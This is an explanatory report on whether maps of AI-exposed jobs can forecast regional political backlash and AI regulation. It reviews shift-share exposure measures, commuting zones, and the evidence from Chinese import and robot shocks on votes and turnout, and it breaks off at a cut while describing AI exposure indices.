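# Forecasting regional political backlash against AI from local labor market exposure

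## The forecasting question and the local labor market method

Economists have a standard method for studying how a shock to particular industries affects a country's politics. They score each region by its mix of jobs, with higher scores where more people work in the affected industries. Then they compare changes in employment, and later in votes, between high-scoring and low-scoring regions. They developed the method to study imports from China and industrial robots, which reduced employment in exposed US regions and changed their politics. Artificial intelligence also affects some jobs far more than others, and those jobs cluster in certain places. The forecasting question is whether we can use a map of today's AI-exposed jobs to predict where opposition to AI will arise and which laws will follow.

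Several such maps appeared in 2026. They use AI exposure scores, which measure how far AI could do an occupation's tasks, or how far people already use AI to do them. In *The political geography of AI exposure*, written for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026) averaged these scores over the jobs in each US county. The scores came from Anthropic's data on how people use its Claude model, with double weight on uses in which the model finishes a task with little human input. Of the 100 most exposed counties, 62 had voted Democratic in the 2024 presidential election. Muro and colleagues concluded that the most Democratic counties may become "hotbeds of some of the AI era's most agitated voters". They cautioned that they had found a correlation, not a cause, and that education and other long-standing differences help make those places Democratic.

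A bolder forecast came from Tufts University, whose research center Digital Planet published an index of projected job losses in March 2026. Digital Planet's *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* puts 9.3 million of 151 million US jobs at risk over two to five years, with a range from 2.7 million to 19.5 million depending on how fast employers adopt AI. Bhaskar Chakravorti, who led the research, calls the most threatened places the "Wired Belt", after the Rust Belt of declining factory towns. Angelo (2026), in *Forget the Rust Belt or the Sun Belt*, reported his prediction that white-collar workers there could become a stronger political force than any in recent decades, above all in the swing-state suburbs of Philadelphia, Atlanta, Phoenix and Detroit. (Both Angelo and Fortune (2026), which set the index beside the Chinese import shock, attached a $200 billion income loss to the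 9.3 million jobs. Digital Planet gives that figure as the bottom of its range, and $757 billion as the midpoint.)

### The chain from exposed jobs to regulation

Between a region's exposure score and a law lie several events, and the forecast needs all of them. AI has to displace workers, meaning that they lose jobs or hours because AI does the work. Those workers or their neighbors have to blame AI, and not the president, a recession or their employer. They have to act on it, by voting differently or by protesting. Lawmakers have to respond, and enough of them must do so for a bill to pass. Written out, the chain runs:

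exposure → displacement → blaming AI → votes or protest → lawmakers' behavior → regulation

The forecast fails if any link fails, so modest doubts about each link add up to a large doubt about the whole. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five links holds with probability 0.8 once the step before it has occurred. The probability of getting from exposure to regulation by this route is then 0.8^5, or about 0.33.

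The link from exposure to displacement is already uncertain. Digital Planet defines exposure as how reachable a job is by AI, not how replaceable it is, and uses "vulnerability" for the likelihood of actual job loss. Its vulnerability figures are projections and leave out any new jobs that AI creates. The sevenfold gap between its low and high estimates gives an idea of how much they depend on assumptions about adoption. Muro and colleagues also cite research by Antoniades and co-authors in which AI adoption created jobs and attracted educated workers, so AI may even increase local employment.

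Some forecasters think the chain is shorter. Chakravorti told Angelo that "the threat should be enough to push people into action", and Leicht argues in *AI & Jobs*, an essay on AI and populism, that anxiety about losing work usually drives politics more than the losses do. This is plausible, and it would let a backlash start before any displacement shows up in employment statistics. But it would also make the backlash harder to forecast by region, because layoffs happen in particular towns, while national news can spread fear of them to people whose own jobs are safe. If fear drives the backlash, a regional forecast works only if people in exposed places are more afraid than people elsewhere.

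Digital Planet found that the states most at risk of AI job losses legislate four times as much on AI as the safest ones. In The Fletcher School's *Fletcher's Digital Planet launches American AI Jobs Risk Index*, Chakravorti presented this as a political consequence of the geography of disruption. The timing weakens that interpretation, because the bills came before most of the job losses the index projects. States such as Massachusetts and Washington also have large technology industries and Democratic majorities, either of which could produce AI bills without any local discontent. The District of Columbia has the highest projected loss, 11.3% of jobs, but no AI legislation, and Digital Planet attributes the lack of legislation to the District's unusual status under federal government. The federal government can also intervene after a state has acted, and a December 2025 executive order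 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

### Why economists compare regions

*The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013), a study of Chinese imports, is the model for this kind of research. China's share of US spending on goods rose from 0.6% in 1991 to 4.6% in 2007, while the share of working-age Americans employed in manufacturing fell by a third. These national trends cannot show whether one caused the other, because there is only one national observation a year and much else changed at the same time. The study therefore divided the mainland United States into 722 local economies, each with its own mix of industries, and tested whether those that competed most with China did worse.

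Comparing regions works only if workers stay where they are. If people who lost jobs in one region immediately moved to another, the harm would spread across the country and the regions would look alike. Autor and colleagues found no significant population movement out of exposed regions, and noted that workers without college degrees, who are common in manufacturing, move least. The workers most exposed to AI tend to be well educated. If they move more readily, a regional comparison will miss part of the harm, and some aggrieved workers will vote elsewhere.

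The 722 economies were commuting zones, groups of counties within which most residents also work. Tolbert and Sizer's *U.S. Commuting Zones and Labor Market Areas* drew on journeys to work in the 1990 census to define the 741 zones that most studies use. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Commuting Zones and Labor Market Areas* describes the current calculation. Government researchers measure the tie between each pair of counties by adding the commuters in both directions and dividing by the smaller county's workforce. If 2,000 people commute from a county of 10,000 workers to one of 100,000, and 500 commute the other way, the tie is 2,500 divided by 10,000, or 0.25. An algorithm joins the two most closely tied counties, treats them as one unit, and repeats the process until no two units have an average tie above 0.023.

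Economists prefer these zones to single counties because counties are political units, and a factory that closes in one county lays off people who live in the next. Bartik (2021), in *Measuring Local Job Distress*, found large spillovers, with a change in one county's labor demand affecting employment rates across its whole zone. Metropolitan areas avoid this problem too, but they leave out 61% of counties, mostly rural ones. Zones are also useful for studying political opinion. *Geographic boundaries and local economic conditions matter for views of the economy* found that local unemployment claims best predicted people's opinions of the economy when totaled by commuting zone or by media market.

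The boundaries remain rough. Monte, Redding and Rossi-Hansberg (2017) point out that no set of boundaries eliminates commuting between areas; some residents of Princeton, New Jersey, work in New York and others in Philadelphia. Researchers chose the cutoff of 0.023 to reproduce the 1990 zones as closely as possible, not on the basis of economic theory. The preliminary 2020 version has 592 zones, one of which joins San Diego to three counties near Lake Tahoe, about nine hours away by car. Few people know which zone they live in, as the USDA Economic Research Service acknowledges in its user's guide, so people are unlikely to campaign or vote as members of one.

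### Scoring a region's exposure

A region's score is a weighted sum, which economists call a shift-share measure. In the notation of Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2024), in *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments*, with X for exposure, the formula is:

X_i = Σ_k s_ik × g_k

The letter i stands for a region and k for an industry or occupation. The share, s_ik, is the fraction of region i's workers in industry k, usually fixed at its level before the shock begins. The shock, g_k, is the national change that affects industry k. Region i's exposure, Σ_k s_ik g_k, is the sum of each industry's share multiplied by its shock. Since the shocks are the same for every region, regions differ in exposure only because their shares differ.

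An invented example has two commuting zones and two industries that face Chinese competition. Imports grow by $5,000 per US furniture worker and $2,000 per US electronics worker. All other industries have a shock of zero.

| Industry | Shock per worker | Share in zone A | Share in zone B | Contribution in A | Contribution in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | $5,000 | 20% | 2% | $1,000 | $100 |
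| Electronics | $2,000 | 10% | 5% | $200 | $100 |
| Exposure | | | | **$1,200** | **$200** |

Zone A is six times as exposed as zone B because it has more manufacturing workers and more of them make furniture, where the shock is larger. Autor and colleagues calculated that, across real zones, the size of the manufacturing sector explained less than a quarter of the variation in exposure, and most of the rest came from which goods a zone made. They measured import growth of $890 per worker in the median zone for the 1990s, and a ten-year equivalent of $2,110 for 2000 to 2007. A zone at the 75th percentile was roughly twice as exposed as one at the 25th, a much smaller gap than in the example.

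Exposure alone predicts nothing. To learn its effect, economists relate it to an outcome such as the change in manufacturing employment:

y_i = β × X_i + other measured causes + error

y_i is the outcome in region i, and β (beta) is the effect of one unit of exposure. If the share of adults working in manufacturing fell by three percentage points more in zone A than in zone B, and the zones differed only in exposure, β would be a loss of three points per $1,000 of imports per worker. β is a relative effect that compares more and less exposed places, so it excludes any change common to the whole country.

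The formula carries over to AI with occupations in place of industries and exposure scores in place of import growth. Muro and colleagues' county map shows X_i calculated this way. In the trade studies, import growth had already happened when economists measured it, whereas many AI exposure scores rate what the technology could do. The map also lacks an estimate of β, so a forecaster must either borrow one from the history of trade and robots or estimate it from the few years in which AI has been in wide use.

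### Instrumental variables

Even with good data on imports and jobs, comparing regions can mislead because American demand can affect both at once. Suppose Americans buy more furniture because their incomes are rising. Imports from China go up, but so do orders at American factories, and employment in zone A holds steady or grows. An economist who simply compared regions would see high imports alongside healthy employment and underestimate the harm from Chinese competition.

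The remedy is an instrumental variable, which affects imports but has no other connection to jobs in the regions under study. Autor and colleagues used Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, including Japan, Germany and Australia. If sales of Chinese furniture rise sharply in all of those countries and the United States at the same time, the cause is probably a change in China rather than an American housing boom. Market reforms and entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001 had made Chinese exporters more competitive.

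Economists first use Chinese exports to the other countries to predict how much import exposure each US commuting zone should have had. Autor and colleagues found that each $1,000 of predicted exposure was associated with $815 of measured exposure, so the instrument tracked actual imports. They then related changes in employment only to the predicted exposure, which leaves out any part that American demand may have caused. They also based the predictions on job shares from ten years earlier, in case employers had already cut back in expectation of Chinese competition.

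The method does not rule out every other explanation. Demand for a product such as mobile phones may rise in all rich countries at once, or new machinery may weaken the same industries across those countries and increase imports from China. Autor and colleagues could not rule out the second possibility, but they argued that China's rapid productivity growth made it unlikely to be the main cause. A shift-share estimate can be interpreted as causal only if the shares or the shocks are unrelated to other causes of the outcome, a condition that econometricians have since worked out in detail.

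### From labor markets to electoral districts

People work in commuting zones but elect representatives from districts, and the boundaries of the two match poorly. State officials draw congressional districts to equalize population, and often for partisan advantage, and the lines cut through both counties and commuting zones. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, give the example of North Carolina's 12th district, which ran along a narrow corridor to link parts of Charlotte, Greensboro and Winston-Salem. Rowan County, in the middle of the corridor, was split among the 5th, 8th and 12th districts.

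They solved this by dividing the map into 3,772 pieces, each the overlap of one county with one district. Each piece has the import exposure of its commuting zone, and a district's exposure is the average across its pieces, weighted by their shares of its voting-age population. If 60% of a district's adults lived in zone A of the example above and 40% in zone B, its exposure would be 0.6 × $1,200 plus 0.4 × $200, or $800. This averaging makes the forecast less precise, because it can hide a badly hit town in a district that is mostly doing well.

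District boundaries also change, and 425 of the 432 mainland districts were redrawn between the 2010 and 2012 elections. Over four elections that followed redistricting, 15.7% of redrawn districts switched parties, compared with 3.8% of those that kept their boundaries. A forecaster who ignored this would mistake the effects of redistricting for changes in opinion, so the study excludes the two-year periods in which a district's boundaries changed. Presidential elections are easier to study because every county chooses among the same candidates, but presidents do not pass state AI laws. Passing legislation takes a majority of the whole chamber, so a few highly exposed districts may count for less than many mildly exposed ones.

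### Three meanings of backlash

Backlash here means political action against AI, or against the people voters hold responsible for its effects. Forecasters use the word for at least three outcomes, and they often switch between them without saying so.

One is a swing between parties. This can occur without anyone blaming AI, through economic voting, in which people punish the party in office for bad times whatever the cause. The county map is weak evidence here because it shows how exposed places voted in 2024, not how their votes might change. The direction of a swing is also uncertain. Bove (2026), in *AI is primarily a blue state problem*, argued before the midterm elections that exposed counties could help Democrats while Republicans held power in Washington, or hurt them if they failed to satisfy their existing voters. A March 2026 NBC News poll that Bove cites found the parties nearly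 tied on the issue, with 20% of Americans saying Republicans would handle AI better and 19% saying Democrats would.

Opposition to AI itself may have little to do with where office jobs are. Much of the organized protest has been against the data centers that run AI, which Bove notes developers have been building mainly in rural states. Nevada has new data center construction but ranks last among the states on Muro and colleagues' measure of job exposure. People in exposed occupations also often use AI regularly. Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, found that Democrats hold more exposed jobs than Republicans and use AI more at work. In late 2025, 27.8% of Democrats used it at work weekly or daily, compared with 22.5% of Republicans. The gap in use disappeared once the researchers accounted for education, industry and occupation. Someone may both fear AI and depend on it, and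 an exposure score cannot show which will decide their vote.

Support for regulation can be widespread where neither of the other two is present. In a University of Pennsylvania survey from May 2026, 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Because support is so broad, a map of exposed jobs may add little to a forecast of where people will demand regulation. Trade offers a precedent for treating party and policy separately. Districts that faced more Chinese imports became more likely to elect Republicans, whose party had long favored free trade, while support for protectionist bills rose in safe seats of both parties.

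A general wish for regulation also does not determine which law will pass. Senator Bernie Sanders and the New York state senator Kristen Gonzalez backed moratoriums on data center construction when rising electricity prices had become a campaign issue. In Michigan, the Democratic candidate Mallory McMorrow proposed online safety rules and taxes on wealth that AI creates. A legislature could adopt any of these measures without slowing the replacement of workers.

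## What import competition and robots did to local politics

Economists have traced the path from exposed industries to lost jobs to changed votes most fully for Chinese imports. The fullest account, *Importing Political Polarization?* by Autor and colleagues, examines television viewing, campaign donations and elections between 2000 and 2016. They measured the shock as import penetration, the growth of Chinese imports in an industry divided by the size of that industry's US market in 1991. It rose by an average of 0.71 percentage points between 2002 and 2010. The rise was 0.49 points larger in a district at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th, and Autor and colleagues report most effects as the difference between two such places.

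Autor and colleagues calculated each district's exposure from the counties and parts of counties within it, again using Chinese exports to eight other rich countries as the instrument. They also adjusted for the size of local manufacturing, demographics, region and earlier presidential votes. Their estimates therefore depend mainly on which goods local factories made, and much less on whether a place had factories.

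### Television and campaign donations

In places more exposed to import competition, cable news viewing shifted before congressional election results did. Autor and colleagues compared cable news audiences in November 2004 and November 2012 using data from Nielsen, a ratings company that monitors viewing in roughly 100,000 households. Fox News, the conservative channel, gained about five percentage points more of the cable news audience in the more exposed commuting zones. Import exposure did not change the combined audience of Fox, CNN and MSNBC, so Fox gained share from its two rivals. About four fifths of the eventual shift had occurred by November 2008. Up to 2016, the effect was two to three times larger among non-Hispanic whites than among other viewers of the same age.

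Campaign donations from both liberals and conservatives grew more where import competition was greater. Autor and colleagues divided donors into thirds using the political scientist Adam Bonica's rankings, which order donors from liberal to conservative by the candidates they support. Between 2002 and 2010, donations from the most liberal third grew about 35% more in the more exposed district, and donations from the most conservative third grew about 23% more. The researchers found no statistically clear effect on donations from moderates.

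They interpret this as polarization, but the evidence is stronger for the left than for the right. The effect on liberal donations kept growing, reaching about 55% by 2016, and remained statistically significant. The effect on conservative donations disappeared in 2014 and was imprecisely estimated in 2016. The estimate for moderates was also positive. It was about half the size of the conservative estimate, but the margins of error are wide enough that the two effects could be equal.

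Turnout among registered voters also rose between the 2002 and 2010 elections, by 3.3 percentage points on average and by 2.6 points more in the more exposed district than in the less exposed one. Imports seem to have made elections in these places more intense, drawing in more money and more voters.

### Why Republicans gained seats but not votes

By 2010 the more exposed district had become 11.8 percentage points more likely to elect a Republican to the House, relative to 2002, even though the Republican share of the vote had fallen by about half a point. Autor and colleagues attribute this to where the votes moved. Republicans appear to have gained votes in competitive districts, where a few points can change the winner, and lost them in districts where the loss did not change the winner.

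Three invented districts with equal numbers of voters show how this can happen:

| District | Republican vote before | Republican vote after |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Republican | 70% | 66% |
| Competitive | 49% | 52% |
| Safe Democratic | 30% | 30% |
| Average vote | 49.7% | 49.3% |
| Republican seats | 1 | 2 |

The real figures follow the same pattern. Autor and colleagues counted 129 safe Democratic districts, 124 safe Republican ones and 179 competitive ones. Competitive districts added about 3 points to the overall effect on the Republican vote, safe Republican districts subtracted about 3, and safe Democratic districts subtracted another half point. Exposure also made narrow Republican victories more likely and landslides less likely.

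None of these vote-share estimates is statistically significant, however. The overall estimate is close to zero, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a Republican loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 5, so the vote may still have shifted by several points in either direction. The interval for winning a seat is also wide, from just above zero to about 23 points. Autor and colleagues classed a district as safe if one party won at least 55% of the vote in every election from 2002 to 2010, but imports may have influenced those elections and therefore which districts count as competitive.

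Districts exposed to import competition were no more likely to elect Republicans in 2004, 2006 or 2008. The effect appeared in the 2010 midterm elections, when the surge in imports was largely over, and lasted through 2016. Those midterms brought many members of the Tea Party, a conservative movement within the Republican Party, into Congress. The delay matters for forecasting a reaction to AI, because an analyst who had checked only the first three elections would have concluded that import competition had no effect on who won seats. It also makes the cause harder to establish, because the financial crisis and the election of a Democratic president came in between.

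### Race and the loss of moderates

The kind of politician who won also changed, which party totals don't show. Autor and colleagues ranked each party's House members by their donors' ideology and split them at the 2002 midpoint, separating moderates from more liberal Democrats and more conservative Republicans. Between 2002 and 2016, the probability of having a conservative Republican representative rose by 13 percentage points in the more exposed district relative to the less exposed one. Most of that gain came at the expense of moderate Democrats.

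The direction of the political shift depended on a county's racial and ethnic makeup. In majority-white counties, conservative Republicans replaced moderate Democrats, which added Republican seats. In counties where non-Hispanic whites were a minority, liberal Democrats became 21.5 percentage points more likely to hold the seat and moderate Democrats 21.1 points less likely, so the party's number of seats hardly changed. Because majority-white areas account for about 370 of the 432 districts, Republicans made the net gain. Both kinds of county had the same average exposure to imports, so the size of the shock cannot explain why they responded differently.

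Autor and colleagues discuss several explanations without being able to choose between them:

- **Competition for public money.** Job losses increase claims on government benefits and reduce local tax revenue. White voters may then see conservative Republicans as defenders of their share, while minority voters look to liberal Democrats.
- **Group identity.** Economic loss may strengthen people's attachment to an ethnic or national group. In a model by the economists Gennaioli and Tabellini, the losers from globalization can come to demand less redistribution and more protection from foreigners.
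- **Political opportunism.** Candidates may use divisive issues to bring out their core supporters, and gain more from doing so when times are bad.

The identity theories also predict rising support for trade protection, and House members from exposed districts did vote for more of it. That favors identity over a simple contest for public money, though opportunism could operate alongside either. This evidence also limits the comparison with AI. American office workers who lose their jobs to AI will often lose them to an American company's software, so resentment of foreigners is a less obvious response than it was to Chinese imports.

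Autor and colleagues call their evidence of a political realignment "strong though not definitive", which seems right. Several measures moved in compatible directions, and the change began before Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. But many of the estimates barely reach statistical significance or fall short of it, and the researchers acknowledge that splitting the sample by race increases the risk of a false positive.

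### Incumbents, Democrats and the choice of period

In presidential elections, Autor and colleagues found that the more exposed county moved toward the Republican by 0.9 percentage points between 2000 and 2008, and by about 1 point between 2000 and 2016. Neither result is quite significant at the 5% level. The 2008 result is hard to explain by economic voting alone. Democrats held the White House in 2000 and Republicans in 2008, so voters who simply punished the party in office should have moved toward the Democrats.

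Jensen, Quinn and Weymouth (2017), in *Winners and Losers in International Trade*, found that the incumbent president's party lost votes in counties with many low-skilled manufacturing workers and was especially vulnerable in swing states with many such workers. It gained votes in counties with many workers in high-skilled industries that sell goods or services beyond their own region. Nationally, the president's party did worse when imports rose and better when exports rose.

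The studies disagree partly because they measured different outcomes. Jensen, Quinn and Weymouth measured support for whichever party held the presidency, while Autor and colleagues measured support for Republicans. If voters punish a Republican president in one election and a Democratic one in another, the effect on incumbents can be large while the long-run effect on either party is small. Autor and colleagues also studied only elections in which a two-term president was stepping down, which excludes contests where voters could punish the president directly.

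Many high-skilled service jobs have high AI exposure scores. Workers in these jobs were among those who gained from trade, and voters in their counties rewarded incumbents. If AI displaced these workers, incumbents could lose support in the same places where trade had increased it, so the pattern of discontent over trade would be a poor guide to where AI causes discontent.

Che, Lu and colleagues (2021) found in *Did Trade Liberalization with China Influence US Elections?* that import competition helped Democrats in the early 2000s. They studied a change in tariff policy rather than the growth of imports. Until 2000, the low US tariffs on Chinese goods, which averaged 4%, had to be renewed every year. Without renewal, the average would have jumped to 34%. Congress then made the low rates permanent, which removed a risk that had discouraged firms from investing in trade with China. The study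 measures the shock to each industry as the gap between its low rate and the rate it would have faced without renewal.

Che and colleagues found that moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure increased the Democratic share of the House vote by 2.2 percentage points in the decade after 2000, relative to the 1990s. The effect was smaller in Senate elections and not statistically significant in presidential elections. The Democratic advantage peaked in 2008 and disappeared by 2016.

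This conflicts less with the Republican gains than it seems to. Suppose exposed counties gave Democrats no extra support in the 1990s, one extra point in 2002, two in 2008 and none in 2016. Democrats would gain support and then lose it if measured from the 1990s, but would end a point worse off if measured from 2002, where Autor and colleagues started for Congress. The outcomes measured also differ, since a party can gain votes across exposed counties and still lose the competitive seats.

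Che and colleagues attribute the rise and fall to the parties' positions on trade. In the early 2000s House Democrats were more likely than Republicans to oppose freer trade, partly because a Republican president favored it. After 2010 more Republicans turned against trade agreements, and by 2016 Trump was calling for a 45% tariff on Chinese goods. On this account, voters in exposed places supported whichever party was more likely to protect them.

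Forecasters therefore cannot use an AI exposure map alone to predict which party will gain. They also have to know which party will be more hostile to AI at the time of the election, and that can change within a few years.

### How economists measure exposure to robots

Robots resemble AI more closely than imports do, because the employer replaces the worker with a machine instead of losing business to a foreign rival. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) adapted the shift-share method to robots in *Robots and Jobs*. They counted industrial robots, meaning reprogrammable machines that can do several manual tasks, such as welding and packing, without an operator. This definition excludes cranes, textile looms and software. The car industry had 38% of the robots.

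Chugunova, Keller and Samila (2023), in *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US*, set out the formula as follows, in slightly simplified notation:

Exposure_c = Σ_i l_ci × (ΔR_i / L_i − g_i × R_i / L_i)

Here l_ci is the share of commuting zone c's workers in industry i, R_i is the number of robots in that industry nationally at the start of the period, and ΔR_i is the increase over the period. L_i is the number of workers in the industry in 1990, and g_i is the growth of its output. The second term in the brackets removes robots that the industry would have bought just because it was expanding.

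Suppose an industry has one million workers and 20,000 robots, or 20 robots per thousand workers. Over the period, it adds 30 robots per thousand workers while its output grows by 25%. Output growth alone would account for 5 of those 30 (25% of the original 20), so the shock is 25. If the industry employs a tenth of all workers in a zone, it adds 2.5 robots per thousand workers to that zone's exposure.

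American firms might buy robots for reasons related to local politics or employment, such as a conflict with unions. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used robot adoption in European countries that were ahead of the United States to isolate the part of American adoption that came from better technology. They found that employment and wages in more exposed zones had not followed a different path between 1970 and 1990, before robots spread widely. They also found no strong correlation across industries between robot adoption and Chinese import competition, so the two effects can be estimated separately.

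One more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of a zone's population in work by 0.39 percentage points and its wages by 0.77%, relative to a zone with no exposure. That is about six jobs per robot, including jobs lost in shops and other local services when people had less to spend. The estimated national loss is smaller, at 3.3 jobs per robot, because cheaper goods and higher profits benefit other regions. The national figure relies on a model of trade between regions, because comparing regions cannot measure effects they share.

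Acemoglu and Restrepo found no similar losses from investment in other information technology, so forecasters should be cautious about using the robot estimates for AI. AI is software, and it may replace workers, as robots did, or mainly make them more productive.

### Robots and the 2016 presidential election

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, asked whether robots had helped elect Trump. Across 3,108 counties, they compared the increase in robot exposure from 2011 to 2015 with the change in the Republican vote between 2012 and 2016. In the simplest comparison, the Republican share of the two-party vote rose by 1.3 percentage points more in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. Adjusting for demographics, industry, Chinese imports and differences between states shrank the gap to about 0.4 points.

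Frey and colleagues' preferred estimate is larger, at 1.309 points for each additional robot per thousand workers, or about 0.9 points between the same two counties. Its instrument combines each zone's 1980 mix of industries with robot adoption in US industries. Using the older job mix avoids problems caused by recent local changes. But because the robot figures are American, the instrument can still reflect US-wide causes that made particular industries automate. Acemoglu and Restrepo also subtracted the robots that an industry would have bought because it was growing, which Frey and colleagues did not do.

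A second instrument, European robot adoption, would deal with the problem better, but with all the adjustments included it predicted US exposure too weakly to be useful. Its F-statistic, which measures this strength, was 1.0, and economists usually want a value above 10. The estimate was 6.8 points per robot, with a standard error of 5.9. A causal link between robots and Trump's vote is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that robots reduced employment.

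Frey and colleagues then calculated how the election would have turned out with fewer new robots. For each county they multiplied the coefficient of 1.309 by the assumed reduction in exposure, converted the result into votes, and moved those votes from Trump to Hillary Clinton. The table gives Trump's margin as a percentage of the vote, with a minus sign where Clinton wins.

| | Actual result | 10% less exposure | 75% less exposure | 95% less exposure |
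|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.22 | −0.20 | −2.92 | −3.75 |
| Wisconsin | 0.76 | 0.66 | −0.05 | −0.26 |
| Pennsylvania | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.15 | −0.01 |
| Trump's electoral votes | 306 | 290 | 280 | 260 |

With less robot adoption, Michigan switches easily to Clinton, but Trump keeps the presidency unless Pennsylvania switches too. That requires a near halt to robot adoption, and even then Clinton wins the state by about one vote in 10,000. If the coefficient were only a few percent smaller, Trump would still win Pennsylvania and the presidency. The 95% confidence interval for the coefficient runs from about 0.6 to 2.1, so the data cannot establish whether less robot adoption would have changed the election result.

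The calculation also relies on several assumptions that the regression cannot test. It assumes that one robot has the same effect on the vote in Detroit as in a small town, and that slower automation would have left prices, candidates and campaigns unchanged. Most importantly, Frey and colleagues treated a county with no new robots as if it would have felt no effect, although their coefficient only compares more exposed counties with less exposed ones. If robots made goods cheaper everywhere, or if news about automation alarmed voters everywhere, the true national effect could be smaller or larger than the calculation implies.

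Autor and colleagues made a similar calculation for trade and found that Clinton would have won the same three states if the import shock had been half as large. Both results can be true, because any factor that moved the vote by a fraction of a point can look decisive in such a close election. The results are therefore better evidence that the election was close than that robots or imports decided it.

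Frey and colleagues note that Trump promised to restore jobs in mining and manufacturing and barely mentioned technology. So whatever the size of the effect, these were not votes against robots, and automation may have changed an election without producing any demand for laws to restrain it.

### Vulnerable people within a region

A regional score treats everyone in a county alike, although a factory's new robots threaten its welders more than the nurses who live nearby. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig measured each person's vulnerability in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), a study of 13 western European countries. They used each person's characteristics to estimate which occupations that person would probably have held before robots spread, because someone who lost a factory job to a robot may now work in a shop and appear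 safe. They then combined those probabilities with how easily robots could do each occupation's work and how fast the country was adopting robots.

People more vulnerable to automation were more likely to support radical-right parties. Colantone and Stanig had earlier reported a similar move toward nationalist parties in regions exposed to Chinese imports, a result that other researchers have since reanalyzed. Measuring vulnerability individually can reveal who loses from automation in places where other residents gain, while a regional average hides both groups. This could matter even more for AI, whose exposed workers often live in prosperous cities. But the individual measure identifies which people may turn to the radical right, not which places will elect different representatives, as the regional forecast is meant to do.

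### Voters who stayed home

Studies of vote shares leave out people who stop voting. Chugunova and colleagues examined both robots and Chinese imports across US counties from 2000 to 2008 and from 2008 to 2016. They first checked that the two shocks did similar economic damage. A one-standard-deviation increase in robot exposure lowered annual household income growth by $571 per adult, and the same increase in import exposure lowered it by $762, a statistically comparable amount.

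The political effects were different. The same increase in robot exposure reduced growth in the number of votes by 1.0 percentage point in presidential elections and 1.3 points in House elections. Imports had no significant effect on this growth in presidential elections and increased it by 1.8 points in House elections, though only at the 10% significance level. The difference between the effects of robots and imports is itself statistically significant in both kinds of election, which is stronger evidence that the effects differ than a clear effect for one and an unclear effect for the other would be.

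Other studies of trade and turnout broadly agree but differ in detail. Autor and colleagues found higher turnout among registered voters in House elections. Che and colleagues reported higher turnout in *Does Trade Liberalization with China Influence U.S. Elections?* (2016), but found no significant effect in the 2021 version of the study. None of these studies found that imports reduced turnout.

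Chugunova and colleagues calculate that each additional robot per thousand workers meant about 13 fewer voters, or roughly one million over an eight-year period. Since Acemoglu and Restrepo put the loss at six jobs per robot, more people must have stopped voting than lost work. Those who stopped voting may include workers who kept their jobs but feared losing them. In the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, people with a high personal risk from robots were more likely to expect to lose their jobs within a year. A one-standard-deviation increase in that risk lowered the probability of having voted in the last presidential election by about 12 percentage points, and living in a region with many robots made no further difference.

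The county results are better evidence that automation reduced turnout than the survey result, because they do not depend on estimates of each person's risk. Chugunova and colleagues estimated that risk much as Anelli, Colantone and Stanig did, from characteristics that included the father's occupation and education. They adjusted for the respondent's own age, sex, schooling and income, but family background may affect whether someone votes for reasons unrelated to robots.

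To find out why the responses differed, Chugunova and colleagues showed 835 Americans a newspaper-style article about layoffs at a factory. The stated cause was new labor-saving technology, competition from China or a management restructuring, depending on the group. The three groups thought the layoffs equally harmful. But 49.5% of those who read about automation considered the layoffs inevitable, compared with 30.3% of those who read about trade. Only 6% of the automation group thought the federal government could have prevented them, compared with 21% of the trade group.

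This suggests that people don't vote when they see no political remedy for their losses, but the researchers did not measure whether reading the articles changed anyone's voting. Respondents also came from an online panel and were slightly liberal on average, whereas the people most exposed to robots were mainly factory workers. Readers of the automation article were not indifferent to the problem, since they agreed more strongly than readers of the trade article that politicians paid too little attention to it.

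Campaigns may have reinforced the drop in turnout. Chugunova and colleagues found that regions exposed to robots received fewer and cheaper television ads in presidential races. Those ads were more likely to link jobs to trade and less likely to discuss jobs without mentioning trade. Parties may have seen little reason to address people who were unlikely to vote, leaving those people with even less reason to vote. Weaker campaigning could also have lowered turnout in the first place, so the direction of cause is uncertain. The turnout effect remained after the researchers adjusted for ad spending, so campaigning is at most part of the explanation.

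Lower turnout also complicates the finding that robots helped Trump. If a county has 500 Republican voters and 500 Democratic ones, and 40 of the Democrats stay home, the Republican share rises from 50% to 52.1% without a single new Republican vote. Frey and colleagues measured shares, so their estimate could reflect voters who switched sides, voters who stopped voting, or both. Voters who switch sides might switch back, so they put much more pressure on legislators to pass a law than people who have stopped voting.

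Equal losses of income can thus lead to protest in one case and withdrawal in another. A forecast for AI has to predict both how many people will lose work and whether they will think government could have prevented it. The experience with robots suggests that they may not, which would mean less regulation than one would expect from the economic damage alone. AI may differ if candidates campaign on it, as some did in 2026, because voters would then hear about political remedies that few politicians offered for robots.

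## Measuring how exposed a job or a place is to AI

Trade statistics record US imports from China, and industry data count robots, but nobody has a comparable count of how much AI has reached each occupation. Researchers therefore use AI exposure scores as the shock in the shift-share formula. They have built these scores from comparisons of AI with human abilities, patent texts, ratings of work tasks, logs of conversations with AI systems, and job advertisements. Depending on the source, a high score can mean that AI could do the work, that people already use it for the work, or that employers are hiring AI specialists. None of these shows that AI has displaced workers, and switching scores can change which counties look most exposed.

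Most of the scores start from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of the tasks and abilities that each occupation involves. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) uses a recent version with 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs.

### Abilities and patents

In 2021 Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published the AI Occupational Exposure index (AIOE). According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), which compares seven exposure models, the index starts from ten applications in which AI was advancing quickly, such as reading comprehension, translation and strategy games. Felten and his co-authors linked these applications to human abilities, and those abilities to the occupations that need them. Jobs that depend on reading and reasoning score high, and jobs that depend on physical strength score low.

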